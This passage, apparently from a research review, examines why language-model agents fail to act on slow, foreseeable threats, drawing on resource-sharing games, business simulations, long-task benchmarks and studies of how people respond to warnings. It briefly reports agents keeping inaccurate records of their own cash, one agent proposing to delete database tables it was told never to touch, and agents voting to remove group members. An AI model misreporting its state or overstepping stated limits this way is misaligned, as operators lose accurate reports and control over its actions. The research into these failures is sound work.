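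Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) tried to change models' time preferences in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*. They told twelve models to be either future-oriented or present-oriented, then offered them a few cents sooner or later. Only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini shifted strongly as instructed. Grok-3 gave the same answer in every trial, while GPT-4o shifted in the opposite direction and answered the same question inconsistently. Yet Fish and colleagues had found the same version of GPT-4o to be the most self-consistent of their three models. A preference that depends this much on how researchers ask about it is a weak basis for predicting what an agent will do over hundreds of turns.

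Rios-Sialer and colleagues had more success by adding a pattern to Qwen3-4B's internal activity, which raised the odds of a long-term choice by a factor of about 3.4. The quality of the model's writing fell when they made the pattern stronger. This shows that time preference has some identifiable basis inside the model, but not that it governs behaviour in long tasks.

Mazyaki and colleagues found that DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini favoured earlier payments when a prompt described a national disaster with scarce resources. If agents share this tendency, they might turn to near-term gains just as a threat becomes obvious. But the prompt also told the models to act as human beings, so they may have been imitating how people behave in a crisis.

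### From choices about money to long tasks

None of these studies measured both a model's time preference and its handling of a slow threat. Fish and colleagues ran most of their other tests over many periods but measured patience with single questions. Rios-Sialer and colleagues leave the study of agents to future work. Agents often fail to carry out plans they have just written down, so a stated preference for a later payment is poor evidence that an agent will give something up now for a later benefit.

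Impatience also requires a near-term benefit that the agent values. In a game where only victory counts, a library, like the walls, is useful because it helps the agent win, so the benefit of both comes at the end of the game. Discounting reduces both benefits by about the same proportion, and favours the library only if it is expected to bring a quicker win. Impatience could explain the CivBench defeats only if the agents valued libraries, gold or a rising score for their own sake. They might do so if they treat visible progress as the goal, but a question about dollars and months cannot show whether they do.

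A better test would give an agent a real task and vary the delay before the loss, while keeping the size of the loss and the agent's ability to prevent it the same. Games about shared resources do not isolate delay, but they show what agents do when taking more now leaves less for later.

### Overfishing as a slow threat

Piatti and colleagues introduced GovSim in 2024 to study whether groups of language model agents could share a resource without exhausting it. In its fishery scenario, five agents catch fish from one lake, and the fish that remain double each round, up to the lake's capacity. If S is the stock, H the total catch and C the capacity in the next round, the next stock is

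min(C, 2 × max(0, S − H)).

A full lake of 100 tons can supply 50 tons a round indefinitely, or 10 for each agent. If each takes 11, the lake starts successive rounds with 100, 90, 70 and 30 tons, and the agents empty it in the fourth. Depletion is thus a slow, foreseeable threat. The stock falls visibly for several rounds, its collapse can be predicted with simple arithmetic, and the longer the agents wait to cut back, the more they have to cut.

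In the 2024 experiments, the agents generally failed to cooperate, even when they could reason at length and talk to one another. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, describes the main failure of those weaker models as greedy overharvesting. Under GovSim's original measure, an agent committed a violation if it took more than the whole group could sustainably catch. In Rehm's runs with eight newer models, at most 1.08 per cent of catches were violations.

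The newer models still often failed to sustain the lake's fish stock. Each agent needed 7 tons of fish a round, or 35 tons for the group. A run succeeded if it lasted 12 rounds and no agent starved. Rehm varied the lake's capacity and, in half the runs, let the agents write and vote on binding laws, such as catch limits. Each percentage in the table comes from 40 runs.

| Final capacity | Final sustainable catch | Success without laws | Success with laws |
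|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tons | 50 tons | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| 65 tons | 32.5 tons | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 56 tons | 28 tons | 0% | 2.5% |

The apparent benefit of laws in the full lake was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The lake that shrank to 65 tons is the most relevant to slow threats. It could supply just enough for five agents over the 12 rounds, but only if they anticipated the decline and built up a reserve.

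GPT-5.4 Mini's failure looks more like poor anticipation than a preference for early gains, since even modest consumption can exhaust a resource when conditions change. In the full lake without laws, all five of its runs succeeded, and the results imply that each agent took exactly the 7 tons it needed. In the lake that shrank to 65 tons, all five runs collapsed in the eighth round. If five agents keep taking 7 tons each from a lake of 65, it falls to 60, then 50, then 30, which is too little to feed them.

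The agents may have learned of the decline only as it happened. They could see the current capacity, but the fixed text in every prompt for proposing laws still gave it as 100 tons.

In the harshest lake, extended reasoning raised the success rate with laws from 2.5 to 27.5 per cent. The share of rounds in which the group caught more than the lake could sustain fell from 57.7 to 35.0 per cent. This fits the idea that models choose greedily when their reasoning is limited. But in all 11 successful runs, the number of agents in the group also fell, so restraint alone does not explain the success.

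Rehm's voting experiments give more direct evidence about delayed harm. Agents voted on versions of a law that removed one member of the group. When the removal was immediate and the ballot named the victim, 8.3 per cent of votes were in favour. When the removal was set for a later round and the ballot named no one, 54.7 per cent were in favour. Naming the future victim reduced approval to 32.6 per cent, still about four times the rate for an immediate removal. The agents thus appear to have given the harm less weight when it was delayed. However, delay may not be the only reason, because the later removal depended on the lake reaching a crisis, and voters may have thought it would never take effect.

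### Making agents consider the future

*Navigating Social Dilemmas with LLM-based Agents via Consideration of Future Consequences* (2025) describes an attempt to make agents more far-sighted. In one game, two agents picked apples from two regions, where the apples grew back faster when more remained. Agents told to earn as much as possible stripped both regions early and earned little. The researchers then added statements to the prompt from a psychological questionnaire about long-term thinking, such as one about acting for outcomes that may not come for many years. The agents then waited or moved to the other region when apples ran low, so the apples lasted longer and the pair earned more.

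Long-term motivation worked best alongside practical guidance. All the main experiments included some basic advice, partly to prevent actions that could do irreversible damage. In a comparison with and without this advice, adding it raised far-sighted agents' joint earnings by about 31 and 44 points in the two models tested. For agents that only sought the most reward, it raised joint earnings by 8 points in one model and lowered them by 1 in the other. Agents apparently needed both a reason to preserve the resource and some understanding of how to do so.

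The researchers also changed the models' internal activity to make them either more far-sighted or less so. Stronger changes towards far-sightedness delayed depletion, but beyond a certain point earnings stopped rising because agents left apples they could safely have picked. For an agent facing threats, the equivalent would be to keep building walls after it was safe.

The improvement does not prove that the original agents were impatient. In a game about regrowing apples, a prompt to think about the long term also strongly hints at the winning strategy. An agent that had not worked out the effect of overpicking might respond to that hint as readily as one that understood the effect but gave future losses less weight.

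### Impatience or distrust

Even an agent that values future catches as much as present ones may overfish if it expects the others to do so. Suppose four agents each take 20 tons from a full lake of 100. If the fifth also takes 20, the lake is empty. If it takes only 10, the remaining 10 tons grow to 20 by the next round, and its equal share is 4 tons. The fifth agent gives up 10 tons now for 4 later, so holding back reduces its total catch.

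The formal definition of a social dilemma in *Navigating Social Dilemmas with LLM-based Agents via Consideration of Future Consequences* allows for both greed, where an agent gains by taking more while others hold back, and fear, where an agent that holds back ends up worse off because others take more. The total amount agents take does not show which motive they acted on. Rehm, for example, cites *Draining the energy commons* (2026), by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, for the finding that agents run down a shared reserve like "impatient optimizers", but the study's subtitle calls the problem a coordination failure.

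Giving one agent the lake to itself would help to separate these motives. If it still emptied the lake, distrust could not be the reason, though the agent might have misunderstood the rules rather than discounted the future. If it conserved fish when alone but overfished in a group, its expectations about others would be the more likely cause. In CivBench, distrust would have the opposite effect, giving an agent more reason to watch its rivals and build walls.

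## The view that agents are weak at all long tasks, not at threats in particular

A sceptic can argue that agents' defeats by slow threats need no special explanation, because an agent that forgets its plans, misreads its accounts and repeats its mistakes will also miss dangers. On this view, a long task gives an agent many chances to make mistakes, and missing a threat is one that happens to end the game.

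Some evidence fits this view. CivBench agents dropped plans to found cities as well as plans to check on rivals, and in the office tasks of Zhou and colleagues, an agent broke budget limits more often than safety limits. Observers may also notice missed threats more easily than missed opportunities. An agent's failure to settle a valuable site at turn 50 may decide the game, but nothing dramatic happens at the time to draw attention to it.

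If this view is right, agents should miss opportunities about as often as dangers, and agents that are better at ordinary work should also avoid more disasters. Simulated businesses offer a rough test, because the agent has to do ordinary work, such as setting prices, buying stock or assigning staff, while facing one slow threat, running out of cash.

### Running out of cash

*Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (Han, Qian and colleagues, 2026) puts agents in charge of a consumer lender's finances in a simulation called EnterpriseArena. *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) gives them a software company that starts with no customers. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) has them run a start-up that earns its money from contracts, and *RetailBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has them run a supermarket.

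| Simulation | Length | Starting cash | Survived to the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| EnterpriseArena | 132 months | $15 million | 16% of runs |
| CEO-Bench | 500 days | $1 million | 48% of runs |
| YC-Bench | 1 year | $200,000 | 61% of runs |
| RetailBench | 180 days | 30,000 | 2 of 7 models, in their best runs |

Running out of cash is usually a slow, foreseeable threat. The balance falls over weeks or months, the agent can look it up at any time, and remedies work less well the later they begin. But a company can also fail because its manager sets bad prices, and watching the balance more closely would not help with that.

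### Failing to look and failing to act

Each month in EnterpriseArena, the agent either closes the books, asks for new capital or does nothing. It can also make up to 20 tool calls, one of which returns the cash balance. Closing the books produces accurate accounts, and without them the agent has only raw records and old reports. New capital takes one to six months to arrive after a successful request, so the agent has to ask before its account is nearly empty.

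GPT-5.4 neglected the threat most clearly. It checked the company's position at the start, relied on that information for more than two years, and then stopped engaging until the cash ran out. It did nothing in 99.1 per cent of months, and none of its runs survived. Qwen3.5-397B, a large open-weight model, ran forecasts throughout but never closed the books. It chose an optimistic plan without looking at the company's records, and put off raising money until the cash was almost gone.

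The other agents also failed to close the books in most months. On average across the 11 models, agents closed the books in about 12.5 per cent of months and did nothing in about 81 per cent. An agent that would otherwise do nothing that month gives up no other action by closing the books. Two finance professionals who ran the same company closed the books in 94.3 per cent of months, and both kept it running for all 132 months.

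The accounts may not have saved them, though. Reading the accounts takes a tool call, and the professionals made only about 26 calls in the whole run, so they apparently read few of the 120 or so sets they prepared. They differed more clearly in how they raised money. They each raised $207 million on average from only four or five requests, and built up a large reserve in the first 20 months.

That reserve mattered because most of the agents' failures came around months 40 to 60, when the economy worsened. Agents could look up past economic conditions but had no forecast of future ones, and the chance of raising capital depends on the state of the market. An agent that watched its balance closely but waited for it to fall before raising capital could still have run out of money, so not building a reserve may have done more harm here than not checking the balance.

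At the start of every turn, YC-Bench shows the agent its company's funds, monthly payroll and runway, an estimate of how long the money will last. Grok 4.20 still went bankrupt in two of its three runs. It wrote "Runway down to 1 month" in its notes, and with six days of runway left it accepted a contract from a client whose work it had never completed successfully. He et al. call this "aware inaction", and it is a clear example of an agent seeing a slow threat and failing to respond.

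But Grok was slow to act on other things too. It left one contract neither finished nor cancelled for 81 days, and it averaged fewer than one command per turn. A sceptic would say that it neglected the threat because it was slow to act in general.

### Ordinary bad management

Agents lost much of their money in these simulations through mistakes that had little to do with foresight. In YC-Bench, agents often assigned employees who could not finish a contract by its deadline, or spread them over too many contracts at once. They had exact figures for the amount of work and each employee's speed, so they only had to divide the first by the second.

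Clients are harder to classify. About a third of clients in YC-Bench are dishonest, and once the agent accepts a contract from one, the work at least triples. The agent then usually misses the deadline and pays a penalty of 35 per cent of the advertised reward. YC-Bench attributes 47 per cent of bankruptcies to a failure to identify these clients. An agent cannot foresee the first bad contract, but it can look up each client's record of successes and failures, so the danger is foreseeable by the third or fourth bad contract. In two-thirds of runs, the agent's notes never mentioned a client to avoid.

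Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote down a good rule, to take one contract at a time, but accepted four on the next turn and went on to average more than seven at once. This looks like the knowing-doing gap, but the standing instructions told every agent to run several contracts at once when possible, so Sonnet may have been following those instead of its own rule. Its handling of cash is harder to excuse, because its notes still listed a balance of $152,000 when the real one had fallen below zero, although the correct figure appeared at the start of every turn.

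RetailBench provides the most detailed breakdown of poor management. The supermarket starts with 30,000 in cash and pays 600 a day in rent, so a manager who bought and sold nothing could keep it open for 50 days. In their best runs, four of the seven models lasted between 58 and 73 days, not much longer than if they had done nothing. Zhang and colleagues identify three failures:

- **Incomplete evidence.** Agents placed orders and changed prices without looking up what they needed to know. GPT-5.5 checked every important kind of evidence before 96.9 per cent of its actions, while Grok-4.3 never did.
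- **Surface-level decisions.** Agents chose the cheapest of five suppliers 55.6 per cent of the time and the best in quality 21.5 per cent of the time, which is about what random choice would give. Poor quality led to returns and bad reviews.
- **No consistent policy.** Agents dealt with between one and eight products a day, although the better-run stores sold more than 30. They gave no attention to between 33 and 88 per cent of the products that were selling best or had run out.

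Choosing a supplier on price alone resembles neglect of a slow threat, because the harm comes later and the agent can look up return rates before it orders. The narrow attention in the third failure is more general. It led agents to miss opportunities to sell popular products as well as to let shelves run empty. Once something had visibly gone wrong, the two surviving models rarely ignored it. They failed to follow up on fewer than 1 per cent of stockouts, returns and expired goods, about the same as a scripted policy with privileged access to the simulator's data. They attended to existing problems but missed many opportunities, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they were blind to trouble in particular. However, these problems had already happened, and an agent that handles one stockout well may still fail to anticipate the next.

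The two models that avoided bankruptcy also ended with less than they started with. GPT-5.5 finished with a net worth of 24,351 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro with 10,121, compared with 131,510 for the scripted policy.

In CEO-Bench, some agents monitored the threat of running out of cash but misjudged it. Every simulated week, the agent had to forecast its cash four weeks ahead. Early in the simulation, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made much more accurate forecasts than Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.20, which went bankrupt in every run. The task already made the weaker agents think about their future cash, so a reminder would probably not have saved them.

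Chen and colleagues also shortened the simulation to 50 days, a tenth of its original length, and none of the models they tested made money. If length were the main difficulty, the shorter task should have been much easier. This suggests that the agents were weak at running this kind of business over any period. But a new company must spend before it earns, and 50 days may be too short to recover what it spent.

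Only three of the 16 models ended any run of the full simulation with more than the $1 million they started with. Their best results were $12.6 million for Claude Fable 5, $11.3 million for GPT-5.6 Sol and $2.4 million for Claude Opus 4.8. A simple rule that uses no language model reached $15.8 million. It fixes prices, usage limits and product tiers, concentrates advertising on a few groups of customers, and adjusts computing capacity to recent use. The comparison favors the rule, because Chen and colleagues tried various settings in the simulator and reported the best, while each agent had to find its strategy during a single run. Still, the rule mostly sticks to fixed choices, so foresight can hardly explain its success, and the agents that fell short of it were losing money on everyday decisions.

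The exact scores may not be reliable, because they changed greatly when the study was revised. The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital* reports an earlier version, in which Claude Fable 5 reached $47.15 million and GPT-5.5 reached $21.3 million. Only those two and Claude Opus 4.8 beat the rule. In the revised results, no model beats it, and GPT-5.5's best run ends with $33,260.

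### Skill and survival

CEO-Bench shows only a loose link between how well agents make money and how often they survive, whereas the sceptic expects agents that are better at ordinary work to survive more often. Qwen 3.7 Max, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.6 never went bankrupt, but even their best runs lost between 63 and 96 per cent of the starting cash. GPT-5.6 Sol multiplied its cash elevenfold in one run and went bankrupt around day 190 in the other two. Claude Opus 4.7 repeatedly cut spending and waited, so it usually survived but ended with almost nothing.

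This does not prove that GPT-5.6 Sol neglected the threat. The score is the cash left at the end, and a bankrupt company scores zero. Sol's three runs still averaged about $3.8 million, while Kimi K2.6 never scored more than $44,000. Under those rules, risking bankruptcy for a chance at $11 million is a much better bet than caution. To call a bankruptcy negligent, someone would have to show that the agent could have reduced the risk without giving up most of the expected gain.

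EnterpriseArena also shows no clear link between general ability and survival. The most successful model, Qwen3.5-9B, was one of the smallest and survived in four of its five runs, while the much larger Qwen3.5-397B survived in one of five. Two equally good models would differ by at least that much about one time in five, so the result is too weak to show that small models are better, but it does not support the idea that larger models are safer either. The revised *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* covers 23 models and four agent frameworks. Larger models still did not reliably do better, and agents survived in only 15.4 per cent of runs.

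### How small errors add up

The usual explanation for why agents do worse on longer tasks of every kind is that errors accumulate. If an agent completes each step correctly with probability p, and a single error ruins the task, its chance of completing n steps is p^n.

| Steps correct | 10 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90.4% | 36.6% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 60.6% |
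| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.0% | 95.1% |

An agent that rarely fails at short tasks can still fail nearly every long one, because the chance of an error grows with each step. This also makes progress look sudden, since cutting the error rate per step from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent raises the success rate on a 500-step task from less than 1 per cent to about 60 per cent.

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang and colleagues tested how agents' performance falls as tasks get longer. Their benchmark, HORIZON, lengthens a task by inserting necessary steps or by joining several tasks together. They collected more than 3,100 runs on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots, mainly with GPT-5 and Claude 4 models. Success rates held fairly steady or declined gradually at first, then collapsed. This happened after very few added subtasks on websites, but took more in operating systems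 and databases.

If agents made independent errors at a constant rate, the curve would drop most steeply at the start. A plateau followed by a collapse suggests that agents make more errors per step as the task goes on, although the benchmark's levels do not all add the same number of steps. One likely reason is that errors cause further errors. Wang and colleagues describe an agent whose command failed without any message. The agent assumed the command had worked and based its next commands on a result that did not exist.

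They sorted failures into seven types, using a language model whose labels closely matched those of a human expert on 40 runs. Poor planning and two kinds of memory failure were leading causes. In one kind of memory failure, the early part of the history no longer fits in the context window. In the other, which they call catastrophic forgetting, the information is still in the window but the agent stops taking it into account. For example, an agent told at the start never to touch a database's payments tables later proposes deleting part of them.

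Either kind of memory failure could make an agent miss a slow threat. Wang and colleagues describe email agents that kept storing large attachments and memory files until the mail server stopped working. Each file was harmless on its own, but the agents had no record of how much they had stored in total. They would probably have lost track even if the total had been harmless.

Even so, accumulating errors explain missed threats less well than they explain other failures. The formula p^n assumes that one error is fatal, but an agent that forgets to check on a rival at turn 150 can check at turn 151, so a long warning window should protect an agent that is merely careless. If an agent checked at random on only 10 per cent of turns, it would go 20 turns without checking about 12 per cent of the time. CivBench agents went the last 20 turns without checking in 8 of their 20 defeats, or 40 per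 cent. Random lapses would produce that figure only if the agents checked on fewer than 5 per cent of turns.

The general explanation therefore works only if lapses persist. An agent that has forgotten that a rival can win, or no longer takes this into account, will skip the check every turn until something reminds it. Catastrophic forgetting would produce this pattern, but so would a fixed habit of never checking, which is closer to a specific neglect of threats.

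### Drifting towards one objective

Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, observed lapses of this persistent kind in very simple tasks. They gave two models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, a full record of past steps and asked only for one or two numbers at each of 100 steps. In one task, the model had to keep two levels close to a target of 100. It could raise either level by any amount or leave it alone, while random changes moved both levels up and down. The model received a small reward for whatever it added and a penalty of ten times the deviation if a level went more than 10 above or below the target.

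The models often managed well for dozens of steps and then began to push one level up without limit. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both levels close to the target for about 40 steps, then kept adding to one of them until it was more than 200 too high. In another, it added larger and larger amounts. Near the end, it added 325 units in a single step, when the level was almost 11,000 above the target. Under the task's rules, that step earned a reward of 325 and a penalty of about 110,000. The model saw both figures and could have kept the excess from growing by entering zero.

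In another task, the model divided ten units at each step between two totals, with a penalty for letting them grow apart. Claude 3.5 Haiku started with fairly even splits, but from the eleventh step to the end it gave all ten units to the same total. Telling the models that balance was necessary improved their results but did not eliminate the failure.

Length alone does not explain these failures, because both models largely succeeded over the same 100 steps when they had only one level to control. The context window was also far from full. The failures followed regular patterns, so Pihlakas and Kuriakose argue that the models did not simply lose track or become incoherent. One possible cause is that a model increasingly copies its own recent actions, and so keeps repeating a choice that was right for only a few steps. Another is that training favours maximising one quantity over balancing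 several. The experiments do not establish which is correct.

This kind of drift is narrower than a general weakness at long tasks but broader than a specific neglect of threats. An agent that narrows its attention to building cities would ignore a rival's progress, but it would equally ignore trade or research. The drift would look like neglect of threats mainly because dealing with threats is seldom an agent's main objective. The evidence comes from only two models, both from 2024, and Pihlakas and Kuriakose describe typical failures without reporting how often each occurred.

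### Whether progress is removing the problem

If missed threats are a symptom of general weakness, they should become rarer as agents improve, and agents are improving quickly. The *Remote Labor Index* (2025) tests agents on real freelance projects and counts how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. When it appeared in October 2025, the best agent succeeded 2.5 per cent of the time. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 per cent at high effort. But a freelance project does not usually deteriorate while the agent works on it, so this is mainly progress in ordinary skill.

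*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models than the other business simulations. Each agent managed 20 vending machines for 180 days, starting with 40,000 yuan. Five models completed three runs each, and all 15 runs ended with more money than they started with. GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 309,000 yuan, compared with 211,000 for a rule-based policy. The other four models averaged between 92,000 and 148,000.

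These results are much better than RetailBench's, but running out of cash was also a much smaller threat. Rent on the machines came to 80 yuan a day, so an operator who did nothing would still have ended with about 25,600 yuan. In RetailBench, the supermarket's rent would have used up all its cash in 50 days.

AutoVend contains another slow threat, stock that passes its expiry date, which agents handled well. They lost less than 2 per cent of their stock by value to expiry and early disposal. The daily report listed the expiry status of each machine, so agents had the warning without asking for it. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the lowest losses, but partly because it carried so little stock that a typical machine was empty on about a quarter of days.

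Some of the older weaknesses remained. In 13 of the 15 runs, assets grew more slowly late in the simulation than early on, although changes in the weather and in stock levels may explain some of that. Kimi K3 placed the same order for 21 products six times in about a month. The last order included 80 units of a product that had not sold in that time, when Kimi K3 already had 2,158 of them. GLM-5.3-Flash tried to distribute stock it did not have, corrected the mistake, and repeated it five days later. Shi and colleagues offer these errors as illustrations and do not estimate how common they are.

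Better average results can also hide a specific weakness. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test in which an agent runs a vending machine business for a simulated year and must deal with dishonest suppliers and failed deliveries. The headline score is the final balance averaged over five runs. If four runs end with $10,000 and one business collapses and ends with nothing, the average is $8,000, which is higher than if all five had ended with $7,500.

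The same problem arises within a single task. Suppose slow threats make up 5 per cent of the situations an agent faces. If its success in ordinary situations rises from 60 to 95 per cent, while its success against threats stays at 30 per cent, its overall success rises from 58.5 to about 92 per cent. The share of its failures that involve threats would rise from about 8 to 42 per cent. A specific neglect of threats could therefore be hard to see in weak agents, which fail for many reasons, and become obvious only as the other failures disappear.

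CEO-Bench includes several pairs of older and newer models from the same family, so it gives some idea of whether survival improves along with profit.

| Older and newer model | Best final cash | Bankrupt runs out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | $0.03 million, then $11.31 million | 2, then 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 | $0.07 million, then $2.40 million | 1, then 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5 | $0.04 million, then $0.06 million | 1, then 1 |
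| GLM 5.1 and GLM 5.2 | $0, then $0.05 million | 3, then 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash | $0, then $0.08 million | 3, then 0 |

In the two pairs with the largest gains in profit, the newer model had no fewer bankruptcies than the older one, as we would expect if a blind spot for threats persisted. But the newer models may also have taken bigger risks for bigger rewards. And with only three runs per model, the true rate of bankruptcy could have halved without changing these counts.

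## How people respond to warnings and prepare for hazards

People also fail to respond in time to dangers they could have foreseen. They leave too late to escape hurricanes, let their flood insurance lapse and, in a well-known management game, reorder goods that are already on order. Researchers have studied these failures for decades, sometimes with thousands of participants, so there is much more evidence on people than on agents. This evidence helps show whether a response fails at looking, recognising, deciding or acting. It also includes cases that look like neglect but have another cause, such as when people don't evacuate because they have no car.

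### From a warning to a response

*The Protective Action Decision Model* (Lindell and Perry, 2012) describes how people go from receiving a warning to acting on it, based on research into floods, hurricanes, volcanic eruptions and chemical accidents. The process starts with a warning or a cue, such as a funnel cloud or neighbours packing their cars. People have to receive this information, pay attention to it and understand it, and any of these steps can fail. A tornado warning on an English-language radio station did not reach residents of Saragosa, Texas, who listened to Spanish-language stations. People may also receive a warning that gives a hurricane's Saffir-Simpson category but not know what the number means.

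People's next steps depend on how they see the threat, the protective actions open to them, and the authorities, neighbours and others involved. They then work through a series of questions.

| Stage | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Is the threat real? | Belief in the threat |
| Risk assessment | Could it harm me enough that I need protection? | Motivation to act |
| Protective action search | What could I do? | A set of options |
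| Protective action assessment | Which option is best? | A plan |
| Protective action implementation | Do I have to do it now? | A response |

People who cannot answer one of these questions look for more information. They work out what they need to know, where to find it and whether they need it immediately. Searching can help, because people who confirm a warning may be more likely to follow it. But it takes time, and Lindell and Perry warn that an ambiguous message can keep people searching until it is too late to act. An agent could make the same mistake by repeatedly checking on a threat instead of starting a countermeasure.

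Few people go through every stage in order. A highly trusted official may get residents to leave at once without explaining why. Even people who decide to leave may be unable to, and those who act often seek more information along the way.

People have particular trouble deciding when to act on slow threats. Protection takes time and money they would rather spend on something else, so they often wait until they are sure the danger is close. Many people in the path of a hurricane leave at the last minute, without allowing for the bad weather and heavy traffic that lengthen their response time as the warning window shrinks.

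Delaying is even easier when there is no deadline. Lindell and Perry give the example of a forecast with a 67 per cent chance of a damaging earthquake over the next 30 years. If the risk is constant, that is about 3.6 per cent a year, or less than 0.1 per cent in any one week. Waiting another week to bolt a house to its foundation is therefore almost always harmless, and the owner can repeat that reasoning every week until the earthquake comes.

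People monitor a threat closely when they think it is near. After the first ash and steam eruptions at Mount St Helens in 1980, many residents checked the radio at least four times a day. When a threat has no clear location or deadline, people tend to stop searching for information and notice only the news that reaches them. Lindell and Perry also report that panic is rare, and that people respond badly more often because they lack information than because they reason poorly. That fits the explanation that agents fail because they do not check on the threat.

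### What makes a warning effective

In *Communication of Emergency Public Warnings*, Mileti and Sorensen (1990) reviewed more than 200 studies of warning systems and how the public responds to them. They found that people's response to a warning depends on its source and on whether it is consistent, credible and accurate. Response also varies with people's age, gender and experience of earlier emergencies. They recommend that a warning name the hazard, the place, the time, the source and what people should do.

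Warnings often give incomplete advice. Lindell and Perry describe notices about contaminated water that tell people to boil their drinking water, but not whether they also need to boil water for brushing their teeth or making ice. Someone who fully believes such a notice may still get ill.

Warnings may also lose their effect if too many are false. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) note in *Cry Wolf Effect?* that about 75 per cent of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms. Even so, by the earlier formula, responding is worthwhile if the burden is less than a quarter of the harm it would prevent. A few minutes in a basement can easily meet that condition, although the risk to any one household is well below one in four, because a tornado that does strike the warned area will miss most of its houses.

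Researchers disagree about whether false alarms make people less careful. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared casualties from US tornadoes between 1986 and 2004. Other things being equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people in places where a higher share of warnings were false alarms. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share was associated with 12 to 29 per cent more deaths. However, Simmons and Sutter did not observe who took shelter, and places with many false alarms may differ in other ways that affect casualties.

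In four surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States, Lim and colleagues found that neither the number of warnings in a county nor the share that were false predicted whether people took protective action. Respondents had little idea of the true share of false warnings, and those who believed it was higher were more likely to take shelter. However, in other survey data, people in counties with more false alarms responded less, even though they did not perceive more false alarms. Both findings rely on what people say they do.

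In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) tested how false alarms affect people's decisions. Participants repeatedly decided whether to salt a town's roads, using a temperature forecast and advice from a computer. They paid a large penalty if they left the roads untreated and the temperature fell below freezing. Different groups received advice with different rates of false alarms. Very high and very low rates both led to worse decisions, while a slight reduction in false alarms made no significant difference. People followed the advice more often and made better decisions when the forecast also gave the probability of freezing.

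The experiment suggests that false alarms matter most when they are very common, which could explain why modest differences between counties are hard to detect in surveys. It also measures decisions directly, but participants give up only points to salt imaginary roads, which is less disruptive than interrupting a family's evening to take shelter.

An accurate warning can also fail if it comes too early. According to Black and Ashley (2011), tornado warnings issued up to about 15 minutes ahead reduced casualties, while those issued earlier were associated with more deaths than no warning. When no tornado appeared, people may have decided the alarm was false. With a slow threat, they have much longer to reach that conclusion. In the office tasks of Zhou and colleagues, agents also heeded a danger less when they had read about it several screens earlier, but probably because the fact had less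 influence from further back in the context, not because they doubted it.

### Preparing before a warning

People have to do most of their preparation before anyone issues a warning. In *The Ostrich Paradox* (2017), Robert Meyer and Howard Kunreuther, professors at the Wharton business school, attribute poor preparation to six biases. Several of the agents' failures resemble these biases.

| Bias | What people do | Similar behaviour in agents |
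|---|---|---|
| Myopia | Consider too short a period when weighing costs and benefits | Choosing the best-looking next step |
| Amnesia | Forget the lessons of past disasters too quickly | Abandoning plans after losing the record of them |
| Optimism | Underestimate the chance that they will suffer a loss | Adopting an optimistic financial plan without reading the records |
| Inertia | Keep to the status quo when unsure what to do | Repeating an action after it has stopped being useful |
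| Simplification | Consider only some of the relevant facts | Choosing suppliers on price alone |
| Herding | Copy what others do | No clear example in the tasks described so far |

The list is more useful for suggesting causes than for establishing one, because almost any failure to prepare fits at least one of the six, and a family without flood insurance might fit all of them. The comparison with agents is also loose. People forget a flood gradually, whereas an agent can lose a plan in a single step when its harness truncates the history.

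Flood insurance provides unusually good data because cancelling a policy leaves a record. The National Flood Insurance Program is the main provider of flood cover in the United States. Of the 841,000 new policies it issued in 2001, 73 per cent were still in force after one year, a third after four years and a fifth after eight, according to figures Kunreuther presented (Carrier Management, 2013). Michel-Kerjan, Lemoyne de Forges and Kunreuther (2012), in *Policy Tenure Under the U.S. National Flood Insurance Program (NFIP)*, examined every policy in the programme from 2001 to 2009 and found that the median new policy lasted between two and four years.

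Households dropped their policies at different rates. If 27 per cent of the remaining policyholders had left each year, only about 8 per cent would have remained after eight years, but 20 per cent did. Many left early, while others kept renewing out of habit. Some of those who left had a good reason, such as having sold the house.

Experience gives people little help in deciding whether to buy flood insurance. A house with a 1 per cent chance of flooding each year has a 92 per cent chance of staying dry for eight years. An owner who judges the insurance by whether it has paid out will usually conclude it was a waste of money. An agent that checks on a rival ten times and finds nothing could likewise wrongly conclude that checking is useless.

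Insurance requirements may keep people insured when experience does not. Borrowers in high-risk flood zones generally have to buy flood insurance as a condition of their mortgage. Resources' *Who Holds On to Their Flood Insurance* suggests that this requirement and the higher risk both help explain why people in those zones keep their policies longer.

Governments also underprepare, and voters may be part of the reason. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared disaster spending with election results in the United States and found that voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief after a disaster, but not for spending on preparedness beforehand. They estimate that a dollar spent on preparedness prevents about $15 of future damage. An official who understands this may still spend the money on relief to win the next election, so failing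 to prepare does not prove a lack of foresight.

### Foresight and means

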